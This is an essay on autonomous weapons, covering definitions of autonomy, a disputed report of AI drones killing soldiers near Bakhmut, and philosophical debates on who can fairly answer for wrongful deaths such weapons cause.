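# Who answers for an autonomous weapon? Human responsibility and resilience in so-called fully autonomous systems

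## What does "fully autonomous" mean, and where do people remain?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Examples include guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, and some small drones with image-recognition software. Armed forces value these weapons because they are fast and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Opponents argue that these weapons breach the law of war, degrade the people they kill, and leave nobody to hold accountable for a wrongful death. States have discussed them for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but the talks have produced no binding rules, as Gerald Mako pointed out in Small Wars Journal's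 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

People design, approve and launch every so-called fully autonomous weapon, and they decide where it may operate. One claim is that some identifiable person among them must answer for what the weapon does. A second claim, from safety research, is that these people are the system's main source of resilience, meaning its capacity to adapt and keep performing acceptably when events depart from what the designers expected. Both claims have serious critics. Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's choice of victim, and some researchers doubt that a human supervisor adds much. These disputes are hard to judge without knowing where people make decisions, and the phrase "fully autonomous" is a poor guide to that.

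### In, on and out of the loop

The definition above follows the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, and it requires less than the word "autonomous" might suggest. As Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy*, a person still has to switch the weapon on, the weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, and it counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, as long as it can pick its targets without the operator.

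Military writers usually describe human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must give informed approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can step in if it malfunctions. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The person in this scheme is the operator, who activates the weapon and, where possible, supervises it. The scheme leaves out the commander, the officer who authorises the weapon's use and sets its limits, and who may have finished that work hours earlier.

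Weapons that attack without further human input are about forty years old. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. His main example is the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that sits on the decks of warships. When more missiles come in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the algorithm and the gun finds and shoots at them unaided. Schraagen describes the mechanism: operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach, and the gun then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever falls inside the limits. That includes a friendly craft, if it happens to match. The crew can physically disable the gun, so a human is on the loop. (Schraagen says that the Phalanx contains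 no AI; Horowitz puts weapons of this kind under "good old-fashioned AI". The design dates from the 1970s either way.)

Radar-seeking missiles involve the person less. A pilot who believes there is a legitimate enemy radar ahead presses the launch button. After that, without supervision, the missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz adds that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. He still calls this missile semi-autonomous, presumably because the pilot had a particular target in mind. The Harpy, a munition that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria, counts as autonomous. In a 2015 paper that Schraagen discusses, Horowitz and Paul Scharre distinguish guided munitions, which go after a target that a person already knows, from autonomous weapons, which go after any member of a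 class of targets within a broad area.

A weapon can have nobody in control for the last minutes of its flight and still not count as autonomous. More recently, such weapons have become able to look for different kinds of target. A radar is an object that broadcasts its own position, but Horowitz describes newer munitions whose software searches successive camera images for a target such as a Russian tank. The same technique is not limited to tanks.

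### The case against "fully"

Some of the people who build and study these machines reject the phrase "fully autonomous", and many of them want more autonomy rather than less. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, finished a study of autonomy in military systems. Its terms of reference included looking for more aggressive applications of the technology, according to Murphy and Shields (2012) in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. The Board found that the Pentagon was using too little autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) reports that the Board also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". The covering memorandum to the Board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) states that the machines are valuable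 for extending and complementing what people can do, rather than for directly replacing them.

*Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (Goldsmith) quotes the Board's statement that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". The Board's reason comes from its definition of autonomy, reproduced in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within specified boundaries, "self-governing". On this view, a machine is autonomous at particular tasks, within limits that somebody set, and no machine is autonomous in general.

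The comparison with soldiers is partly sound, because a soldier on patrol also chooses whom to shoot within orders, training and rules that other people wrote. Unlike a drone, though, a soldier can explain the choice afterwards and stand trial for it. Supervision "at some level" is also a very loose standard. The Harpy meets it only in the sense that somebody planned its mission and launched it.

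*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, starts from the Board's report and takes its argument further. Its list of myths, reproduced on a University of Colorado Boulder page of the same title, includes the beliefs that autonomous systems are fully autonomous, that full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need to collaborate with people, and that autonomy is a single scale. The last is wrong because a machine may be able to manage without help yet have hardly any freedom to direct itself, or the reverse. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, by Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), adds that when an organisation introduces automation, its operators stay but their jobs change, because they take on the extra work of monitoring it.

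Horowitz said the AI company Anthropic did everybody a disservice by using the term "fully autonomous weapons" in its dispute with the Pentagon, "because nobody knows what they mean". Tan (2026) makes a similar point about the term "autonomous weapons" in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Schraagen shows that definitions of autonomy differ widely. David Kaber, an engineer who studies automation, requires an autonomous agent to have viability (it can keep functioning in its environment), independence (it can perform without help) and self-governance (it can set its own goals and work out a strategy). A machine that lacks any of the three is merely automated. The Phalanx and every other weapon in service fail this test because they do not set their own goals. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard reviewed twelve definitions and proposed their own,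 which requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Schraagen interprets this as requiring a system that learns. He thinks commanders would refuse such a weapon because they could not predict what it would do. Under these demanding definitions, no existing weapon counts as autonomous, and the lethal machines that already exist are called "highly automated" instead.

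Schraagen proposes the term "bounded autonomy", modelled on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon held that people reason sensibly, but only about a simplified model of a world too complex for them. Schraagen argues that a weapon likewise acts by itself only with respect to a simplified model of its surroundings, and that people set the boundaries. He separates "platform autonomy", the weapon's capacity to select and engage targets, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the weapon should do and within what constraints. The second term is confusing because mission autonomy belongs to humans. Designers, testers, lawyers, planners and commanders do this work, often hundreds of people over months. He compares looking only at the time after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation made likely.

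One could reply that a weapon that chooses its own target is autonomous in the sense that matters, however many people worked on it beforehand. Schraagen reports a version of this objection from the philosopher Linda Eggert, who argues that human control before activation hardly shows that control afterwards is unnecessary. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later selects which person to attack, possibly for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the people who programmed a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 "selected a target category, not a victim".

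Schraagen answers that if a weapon's behaviour differs from its programming in this way, the testers did their job badly and commanders should not accept it. I don't think this meets Eggert's objection. Her weapon could work exactly as tested, hitting only combatants, and still no person would have chosen the one who died. Schraagen also concedes that surprise is "continuous and ever-present" and that test conditions may not represent conditions of use, so the weapon's boundaries are only as good as the forecast used to set them. In his favour, the bomber crews of the Second World War did not choose individual victims either, and nobody called their bombs autonomous. But a bomb's victims depend on where it falls, whereas a drone's depend on what its software recognises. "Autonomous" is an adequate word for that difference, and "fully" adds only the suggestion that people are no longer involved.

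### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that Ukrainian forces had once sent ten quadcopters with onboard AI to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. In his account, reported in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then entered "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones went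 to look afterwards and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This is about as far out of the loop as a human can be. The table lists the decisions that people make over the life of any such weapon, and what the press has reported about each one for this weapon. Where the press has reported nothing, somebody still made the decision, if only by neglecting the question.

| Decision | Who normally makes it | Near Bakhmut |
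|---|---|---|
| **Before the attack** | | |
| Whether to allow attacks without human confirmation | Government, defence ministry | The ministry bans AI from the final stage of an attack. Whether the ban already applied, and whether anyone granted an exception, is unclear |
| What to build, and what the software should recognise as a target | Developer's managers and engineers | Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology; the target classes are not public |
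| Whether tests justify using it | Testers, procurement officials | Unknown |
| Whether to use it on this occasion | Commander | A military unit ran the test during a counter-offensive |
| Which area, which route, when the attack mode begins | Commander, planners | A set stretch of front, after about ten minutes' flight |
| Whether civilians or friendly troops may be there | Commander, intelligence staff | Unknown |
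| Whether to keep a link for watching and recall | Designers, commander | No link |
| When to launch | Operator | Ten quadcopters launched |
| **During the attack** | | |
| Whether to approve, watch or stop each strike | Operator | Nobody could |
| **After the attack** | | |
| Whether and how to inspect the result | Unit, commander | Piloted drones surveyed the area |
| What to conclude, record and report | Commander, investigators | The observers inferred that the drones had killed the soldiers |
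| Whether to use it again, change it or withdraw it | Commander, ministry, developer | A single test; officials later discussed relaxing the ban with companies |
| Whether to tell the public | Government, developer | Kokhanovskyy did so about two years later |

Humans have a role in every one of the thirteen stages except the one in which people died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that when jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone can be judged only by what humans put into it before launch.

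The story is plausible but unproven. Nearly all of it, including the number of drones, the mode, the missing link and the deaths, rests on Kokhanovskyy, who was not a direct witness. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, he said that a military unit had carried out the test and that he had not overseen it himself. Mako notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the story. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that nobody has published footage of the attack or other direct evidence. Bodies and a wrecked truck on a heavily contested front could also have had other causes. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in such technology, since he now runs a company called Aero Center. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, the company had no part in the test but is building an automated interceptor, for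 which the rules still require an operator's final command. However, the technique he describes is modest by current standards, and a developer gains little from inventing a test that his own government might disown. Retellings tend to be firmer than the original claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article treats the deaths as established and changes "a couple of soldiers" to "at least two combatants".

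The date is also uncertain. Mako dates the test to around mid-2024 and Tom's Hardware to 2024, and both fit Kokhanovskyy's "two years ago". But he also said it happened during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counter-attack, or "two years ago" may have been a rounded figure. Mid-2024 is the best estimate available, but the test could have taken place up to a year earlier.

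The Bakhmut claim follows earlier reports of a "first". A UN panel's report of March 2021 described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the report did not make clear whether they had killed anyone. In 2023 New Scientist reported attacks by a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, as the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", but HuffPost Greece says that those attacks were on vehicles, with no reported deaths. The Bakhmut claim differs because someone connected with the weapon says it killed people.

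### Who answers, and what holds up under surprise

Suppose that the truck near Bakhmut had carried civilians. Four words that people often use interchangeably would then pick out different things.

Responsibility can mean a duty to see that something is done properly, or fault for failing in that duty. The commander had a responsibility, in the first sense, to find out who might be in the area. If he didn't, he is also responsible in the second sense.

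Accountability is an arrangement in which someone can require a person to explain a decision and can judge the explanation. The accountable person is an identified human who must give that explanation and who faces consequences only if it is inadequate. Judging the explanation requires evidence, and Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

Legal liability means that the law can impose consequences, such as imprisoning a person or ordering a state or company to pay compensation. It sometimes applies without fault. For example, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it made the product with care.

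Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach. It requires no procedure, so people can blame an operator who only pressed the launch button.

A person can have one of these without another, or without the power to act on it. In his slides *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015), an engineer who has studied automation failures since the 1980s, warns that autonomy "creates gaps between responsibility and authority". A person may still have the duty to prevent a bad outcome after losing the means to do so.

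Reliability, robustness and resilience also need careful definition. Schraagen defines a reliable system as one that gives the same output for the same input. A Phalanx that fires at everything within its limits of speed and angle is reliable, even though it will fire at a friendly aircraft that falls within them. A robust system keeps working across variations that its designers foresaw, such as rain, glare or a change of camera angle. A surprise is an event outside the conditions for which the designers built and tested the system. A resilient system adapts to such an event, whereas a brittle one suddenly collapses.

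Woods argues that machines are brittle because they are literal-minded and "can't tell if their model of the world is the world they are in". The software may do the right thing for the situation it represents when the real situation is different, and he gives people the job of noticing and repairing the mismatch. On a ship, that could be a sailor who recognises the friendly aircraft and shuts the gun down. Near Bakhmut, nobody could do that job once the drones had switched to Terminator mode. If the counter-offensive had moved faster than planned and Ukrainian infantry had entered the search area, their commander might have known but could not have called the drones back.

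## Why must a person answer for the weapon, and can anyone fairly do so?

A commander who cannot call his drones back can still explain why he sent them, which the drones cannot do. In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and the engineer David Woods drew on this difference to propose replacements for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's laws, from his science fiction, forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself, unless protecting itself conflicts with either of the other duties.

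Murphy and Woods complained that these laws put the robot in charge of safety. That assumes what they call functional morality: a robot with enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions. They wanted engineers to think about operational morality instead, which ties whatever a robot does or fails to do to the decisions, assumptions, analyses and investments of the people who invent, build, commission, deploy and handle it. Their own first law is therefore a law for humans. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. (Their other two laws deal with how robots should respond to people in different roles, and with passing control smoothly between machine and human.)

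They describe accountability as a cycle. People know that someone may later ask them to explain their decisions, so they keep records, check their assumptions, and sometimes decide against the risky option. If someone does ask and the explanation is inadequate, the person suffers for it, and everyone watching learns what an adequate explanation looks like. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators could see what a robot was doing when things went wrong. They also suggested that developers imagine what a group of experts, writing about their robot after an accident, would say about its safety and the developers' professionalism.

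### Why somebody must answer

Combined with some moral philosophy, the cycle gives an argument that a person must answer for an autonomous weapon:

1. When an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, somebody must answer for the death.
2. To answer, one must be able to explain what happened and to bear the consequences if the explanation is inadequate.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot do this.
4. The people who designed, approved and launched the weapon can.
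5. So one or more of those people must answer.

A hypothetical case can test this. A commander sends a munition with image-recognition software to search a few kilometres of road for armoured vehicles. Testers have run the software on thousands of images, including some of ambulances, and it passed. Intelligence officers report no medical traffic on the road. An ambulance appears, and the munition destroys it, killing the crew and a patient. Engineers later work out that the software misclassified the ambulance as an armoured vehicle because of the combination of a tarpaulin on the roof, mud over the red cross and a low sun. No test included that combination, and nobody had thought of it.

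Nobody answers for a death by lightning, so the claim that somebody must answer for a death caused by an autonomous weapon needs an argument. Accountability has roughly four purposes. It gets victims redress, such as compensation or an apology. It deters carelessness, because people who expect to be questioned have a reason to be careful. It helps correct mistakes, because a good explanation shows what to change. It also expresses respect for the dead.

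Sparrow (2007) argues mainly from respect in *Killer Robots*, the paper that started much of the philosophical debate on these weapons. In his view, the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them. An army that fails to do this treats them "like vermin". He also holds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow adds the practical argument that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and armies will fight accordingly. The political theorist Michael Walzer had argued more generally in 1977 that there can be "no justice in war" without, ultimately, "responsible men and women" (quoted in Himmelreich, 2019).

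Some of these purposes can be met without holding a particular person responsible. A government fund could compensate the ambulance crew's families, and engineers could repair the software without accusing anybody. But deterrence requires someone who stands to lose something. Respect seems to require someone too, because families who receive a cheque from an office that had no part in the attack still don't learn why it happened or who decided to run the risk.

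Sparrow objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them. He accepts that accidents happen in war and calls them regrettable failures to live up to the rules. His premise is therefore more modest, and more plausible, than the claim that somebody must answer for every wrongful death. A single case like the ambulance also doesn't settle much, because his objection depends on whether such cases are rare or normal.

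Himmelreich accepts for the sake of argument that it is bad when nobody is responsible, but he hesitates to think so in general. He points out that animals also act on their own and can't properly be blamed, and nobody treats every dog bite as a moral crisis. But people do usually ask who owned the dog and whether it was on a lead.

### Could the machine answer?

Suppose the families tried to get what they were owed from the munition itself or, since it exploded, from another one running the same software. It has no money, so any redress would come from whoever owned or insured it. It cannot fear punishment. Engineers can retrain it, but then the engineers are correcting its behaviour, and someone had to instruct them to do so.

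Machine explanation is more feasible than it seemed in 2009, when Murphy and Woods treated open-ended conversation as something machines could not do. Software can now produce a fluent account of almost anything, including its own choices, but that account may not describe the process that led to the attack. Even a perfect account would complete only half of the cycle, because the machine would have nothing to lose if the families found the account inadequate.

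Sparrow asks whether the machine could have something to lose. He argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of blame and punishment, and that punishment must make its object suffer. One could dock a robot's wages, restrict its movements or destroy it, but these count as punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that people find morally compelling, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. He imagines a grieving relative asking whether the machine has suffered enough and being told that there is friction in its gears because nobody has oiled it.

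If engineers ever built a machine that passed this test, it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would be as serious as a soldier's death. That would defeat one of the main reasons for building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the general worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment objection" and treats Sparrow's version as the most developed. A weapon that cannot understand condemnation or be deterred by a threat is an unsuitable subject of punishment even for people who dispute Sparrow's theory and think the point of punishment is to prevent crime or express condemnation.

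The best argument that machines can be responsible is an analogy with companies. Courts fine companies and the public blames them, even though a company has no body to imprison and no feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List observes that corporations and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. He tentatively argues that an AI system could, under certain conditions, qualify as a responsible agent much as a company does.

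List and his co-author Philip Pettit had earlier set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A company can meet these conditions because its directors and lawyers can argue about whether a plan is wrong and then stop it. The munition on the road faced a choice that mattered morally and, in a thin sense, controlled which way it went. But it only sorted images into classes, and no part of it could judge whether attacking an ambulance was wrong, or represent the question. A company also has money, a continuing reputation and staff who can attend a hearing.

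List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to function as a moral agent, or if an agreement transfers liability to somebody who will cover any gap. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, given technical difficulties and other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a gap only by applying rules about group responsibility that have some independent justification. If this is right, the comparison with companies supports holding companies and armies responsible, and the machine's own responsibility is not needed to fill the gap.

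The premise that the machine cannot answer seems safe for existing weapons and any expected soon. The step about people is doubtful. The commander, the testers and the engineers can plainly give an explanation and lose their jobs over it, but it may still be unfair to make them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias named the fairness problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), before the current generation of weapons. The paper is mostly about lifts, robot pets and medical software. He starts from the common philosophical view that it's fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have real alternatives.

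With ordinary machines, he says, the operating manual divides control between the manufacturer and the operator. It describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the candle-maker is. Sometimes neither party has enough control. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

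Matthias argues that learning machines turn this exception into a large class of cases. He describes programmers losing control by stages. A conventional program is a list of instructions, and a programmer can find the faulty line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can examine its learning only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can continue after delivery, and errors are then a necessary part of learning rather than defects. Finally, a machine that moves around on its own may make mistakes where its maker can't see them. Neither the designer nor the operator can now predict what the machine will do, so neither controls it enough to take responsibility. This creates the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong for which no human can fairly be blamed.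 Matthias thinks that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

Schraagen expects commanders to refuse a weapon that keeps learning in the field. That is probably right for now, so the argument's point about a stage with built-in errors mostly doesn't apply to weapons, but its point about unreadable weights still does. The software on the ambulance road never changed after testing, and still nobody could have found the tarpaulin problem by looking inside it.

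Matthias's treatment of statistics is another weak point. He considers the reply that people can predict learning machines on average, for instance that 97 percent of lifts will run close to their best performance, but dismisses it in a footnote because an average doesn't guarantee against errors. But people often take responsibility on the basis of averages. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred can be at fault for recommending it to someone who doesn't need it, though she can't predict which patient will die. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, so knowing the risk is apparently enough for some kind of responsibility.

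Sparrow's version is about weapons and goes further. In his example, an airborne weapon controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, not through a malfunction or targeting error. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps the bombing is meant to frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would be tried for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be tried for the machine's attack and rules out each candidate.

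He starts with the programmers, who are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

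The next candidate is the commanding officer, whom armies prefer to hold responsible. Sparrow grants that this works for existing weapons, which he compares to long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who orders the barrage accepts that risk and answers for the result. But Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for truly autonomous weapons, because their appeal is that they choose their own targets and choose them well, which is more than being unpredictable. If orders influence a machine's actions without determining them, the officer didn't control the decision, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for it.

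That leaves the machine, which cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't fully control but aren't mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that using these weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the punishment. He doesn't think a rule requiring human approval would help for long. Battles are getting faster and enemies will jam the radio link, so armies will be under pressure to drop the rule. Even if they keep it, the person who approves an attack may be relying on a machine's description of the target.

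Sparrow's case against holding the commander responsible depends on the claim that the machine "could" do otherwise than its orders imply, in a sense that means more than being unpredictable. He admits that the nature of this "could" remains "somewhat mysterious". If the machine lacks this ability, his autonomous bomber is only a very complicated piece of artillery, and by his own reasoning the commander answers for it. The ambulance case is like the artillery case, because the munition made an error and had no reasons of its own.

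The artillery comparison has a flaw that Sparrow doesn't discuss. Gunners have measured roughly how far their shells scatter, so they can aim at least that far from a hospital. Testers of image-recognition software know its error rate on their test images, but they don't know how often tarpaulins, mud and low sun will coincide on a particular road, or which other combinations cause errors. The commander accepts a risk in both cases, but with the software nobody can tell him how large it is. Most of the replies to Sparrow depend on whether that makes him less responsible or more.

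Sparrow's conclusion is also odd, because if deploying the weapon is wrong when nobody could answer for its crimes, then an officer who knows this and deploys it anyway does wrong and can be blamed. Sparrow could reply that the officer is guilty of deploying the weapon but not of the massacre, since he would be just as guilty if nothing had gone wrong. That seems correct, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than if no one could be blamed at all.

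Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries about how armies might use these arguments. He thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. Philosophers who defend the idea of a responsibility gap mean it as a reason not to use the weapons, but an officer facing an inquiry could use the same reasoning as an excuse.

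### Who could fairly answer for the ambulance?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain their part to those affected. In a public accountability gap, officials can't give citizens a proper account of what they did. In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise or act on their duties beforehand. Matthias was writing about culpability, and several of the replies to him and Sparrow close one of the other gaps but leave the culpability gap open.

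The simplest reply, from Murphy and Woods, is to look for fault earlier. In their view, designers don't escape responsibility by saying that an event was unpredictable, because disturbances of some kind are virtually guaranteed. Although nobody could have predicted the tarpaulin, anyone who works with image recognition could have predicted that the software would eventually misidentify something. So one can ask whether the engineers set the software to hold fire when its confidence was low, whether the testers told the commander how much the road differed from their images, and whether the commander chose a road that civilians use.

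Anyone who skipped one of these steps deserves blame for something they controlled. This is ordinary negligence, and probably most real cases will involve some of it. But suppose everyone took every reasonable precaution and the ambulance burned anyway. Then there is no earlier fault to blame anyone for. People can still insist that launching was reckless because the size of the risk was unknown, but that argument would make every launch of such a weapon reckless, which is close to Sparrow's conclusion.

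Himmelreich defends the commander's responsibility without relying on negligence. He thinks the gap argument depends on the premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he rejects that premise. On his counterfactual definition, a commander controls an outcome, roughly, if it would occur given one order but not given another, and if this holds across all relevantly similar situations rather than just by luck. Control in this sense doesn't depend on what the order was for or whether the outcome matches it. In one of his examples, a killer uses a method that chooses between victims at random. The killer hopes to kill one victim but kills the other, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

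Part of this fits the ambulance case, since the munition would have destroyed nothing if the commander had not ordered the launch. But in most similar situations the launch would not have led to a destroyed ambulance, because the attack also depended on the mud and the sun. The commander robustly controlled whether people on that road would face some risk from the munition, and he can answer for that. This responsibility is real and perhaps heavy, but he did not have the same control over whether an ambulance crew died.

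Himmelreich limits his argument in two ways. He deals only with control and leaves aside what a responsible person must know, but the ambulance case is difficult because nobody knew. He also considers only commanders who have a real choice, where deploying the weapon risks harm and not deploying it doesn't. In war, holding fire is often dangerous too. If armoured vehicles on the road were about to attack the commander's own troops, both options would put people at risk. Himmelreich therefore shows that distance and unpredictability don't release a commander from responsibility, but blaming the commander also requires showing that he should have judged the risk differently.

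Taddeo and Blanchard, who reviewed the competing definitions of autonomous weapons, think blame is harder to justify than this. They write that, on traditional accounts, a person deserves blame for an effect only if he intended it, caused it, understood that it would follow and could have chosen otherwise. The commander on the ambulance road partly caused the deaths and had a choice, but he didn't intend or foresee them. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore ask whether somebody could accept responsibility beforehand, rather than trying to attribute it after the event. They call this a moral gambit. The people who design, develop or deploy the weapon know that it may do things they can't predict, hope it won't, and agree to take responsibility personally if it does.

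Champagne and Tonkens (2015) made an earlier proposal of this kind in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Someone of high rank would get the social prestige of an office and, in return, agree to answer for whatever the machine does, even without any other causal link to it. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this makes a person responsible in name only and invites scapegoating. Their gambit cannot come with a post, and nobody can be ordered to take it. The person must understand the technology and the place where it will operate, have good information about how the weapon was developed, and be free to refuse. A lieutenant with orders to launch therefore hasn't taken a gambit in their sense. An army would find these conditions hard to meet.

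Taddeo and Blanchard also limit what people may gamble on. They allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, because a lethal weapon puts somebody else's life at stake. Civilians are immune from attack at all times. Soldiers may have given up their immunity, but they did so expecting that if an enemy killed them, it would be on purpose and not because a gamble failed. Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, and they count the destruction of equipment as a non-lethal purpose. A munition that hunts radars could therefore qualify as non-lethal, even though it could kill the people operating the radar. The munition in the ambulance case is for destroying vehicles with crews inside, so in their view nobody should have launched it, however much responsibility they were willing to accept.

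Suppose the commander had accepted responsibility anyway. The families would then have a named person who must answer their questions and could not blame the software. That is much of what Sparrow thought they were owed, but it doesn't obviously make the commander guilty. A man who promises to take the blame if it rains on a wedding has to apologise when it rains, and he may have to pay for the tent, but the rain still isn't his fault. Accepting responsibility creates a duty to answer, while any blame comes from the decision to gamble, and the commander would deserve that blame whether or not he had accepted responsibility.

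Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one responsible person. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that developers are responsible to the extent that the weapon's actions result from its design, and that the officers and officials above it in the military chain of command are responsible to the extent that they enabled or constrained those actions. There is even a view that the trouble with AI is too many responsible people rather than too few. Dividing responsibility works well when several people each did something slightly wrong, which is how many disasters happen. It doesn't help with the ambulance as described, because there is no fault to divide among the people involved.

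A more ambitious version holds the organisation itself responsible. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups are moral agents whose responsibility doesn't reduce to their members' responsibility, and that recognising this may close some responsibility gaps. Pettit's committee paradox shows how a group can do something that no member supports. Suppose a board of three must approve the munition if it meets three conditions: it is accurate enough, its legal review is adequate and the army needs it. One member doubts the accuracy, another the legal review and the third the need. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board approves the munition, although every member thinks it fails one of the conditions.

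Pettit concludes that the board is responsible and that none of its members is. One could object that the members chose the voting procedure and could have refused to sign. Still, the example shows that a decision can belong to an organisation and be hard to trace to a person, and procurement offices make many decisions like that.

Group responsibility would let the families in the ambulance case blame an army, which can apologise, pay compensation and change how it tests software. But to be blamed as a group agent, a group needs a shared way of making decisions. An army or a company has one, but the scattered network of programmers, suppliers, testers and officers behind a weapon does not. Taddeo and Blanchard object that people in such a network may not know what the whole is doing, so it's unjust to treat them as if they shared its intentions. Some philosophers, including Luciano Floridi,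 have proposed holding every member of the network fully responsible regardless of fault, so that everyone has a reason to be careful. Floridi offers this as a feedback mechanism rather than a theory of blame.

Another old worry about organisations is that people hide behind them. The Nuremberg judges insisted that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. If the army answers for the ambulance but no one in the army does, the families may get a letter and a payment, while the officer who picks the next road may never hear about it. A group can reduce this problem by naming someone who must give the explanation on its behalf. That person has a duty to answer because of their position, even if they did nothing wrong.

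*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from an ethics centre at the US Naval Academy, treats responsibility as something institutions distribute, like taxes and benefits, instead of starting with a search for moral fault. The question is then which distribution would be effective and fair. The reasoning comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. No single person can judge a fast machine in a chaotic battle well enough to deserve the whole burden. Institutions also shape what soldiers perceive and what they think they can do, through the equipment and training they provide. Some of the values at stake, such as trustworthy testing, exist only at the level of institutions.

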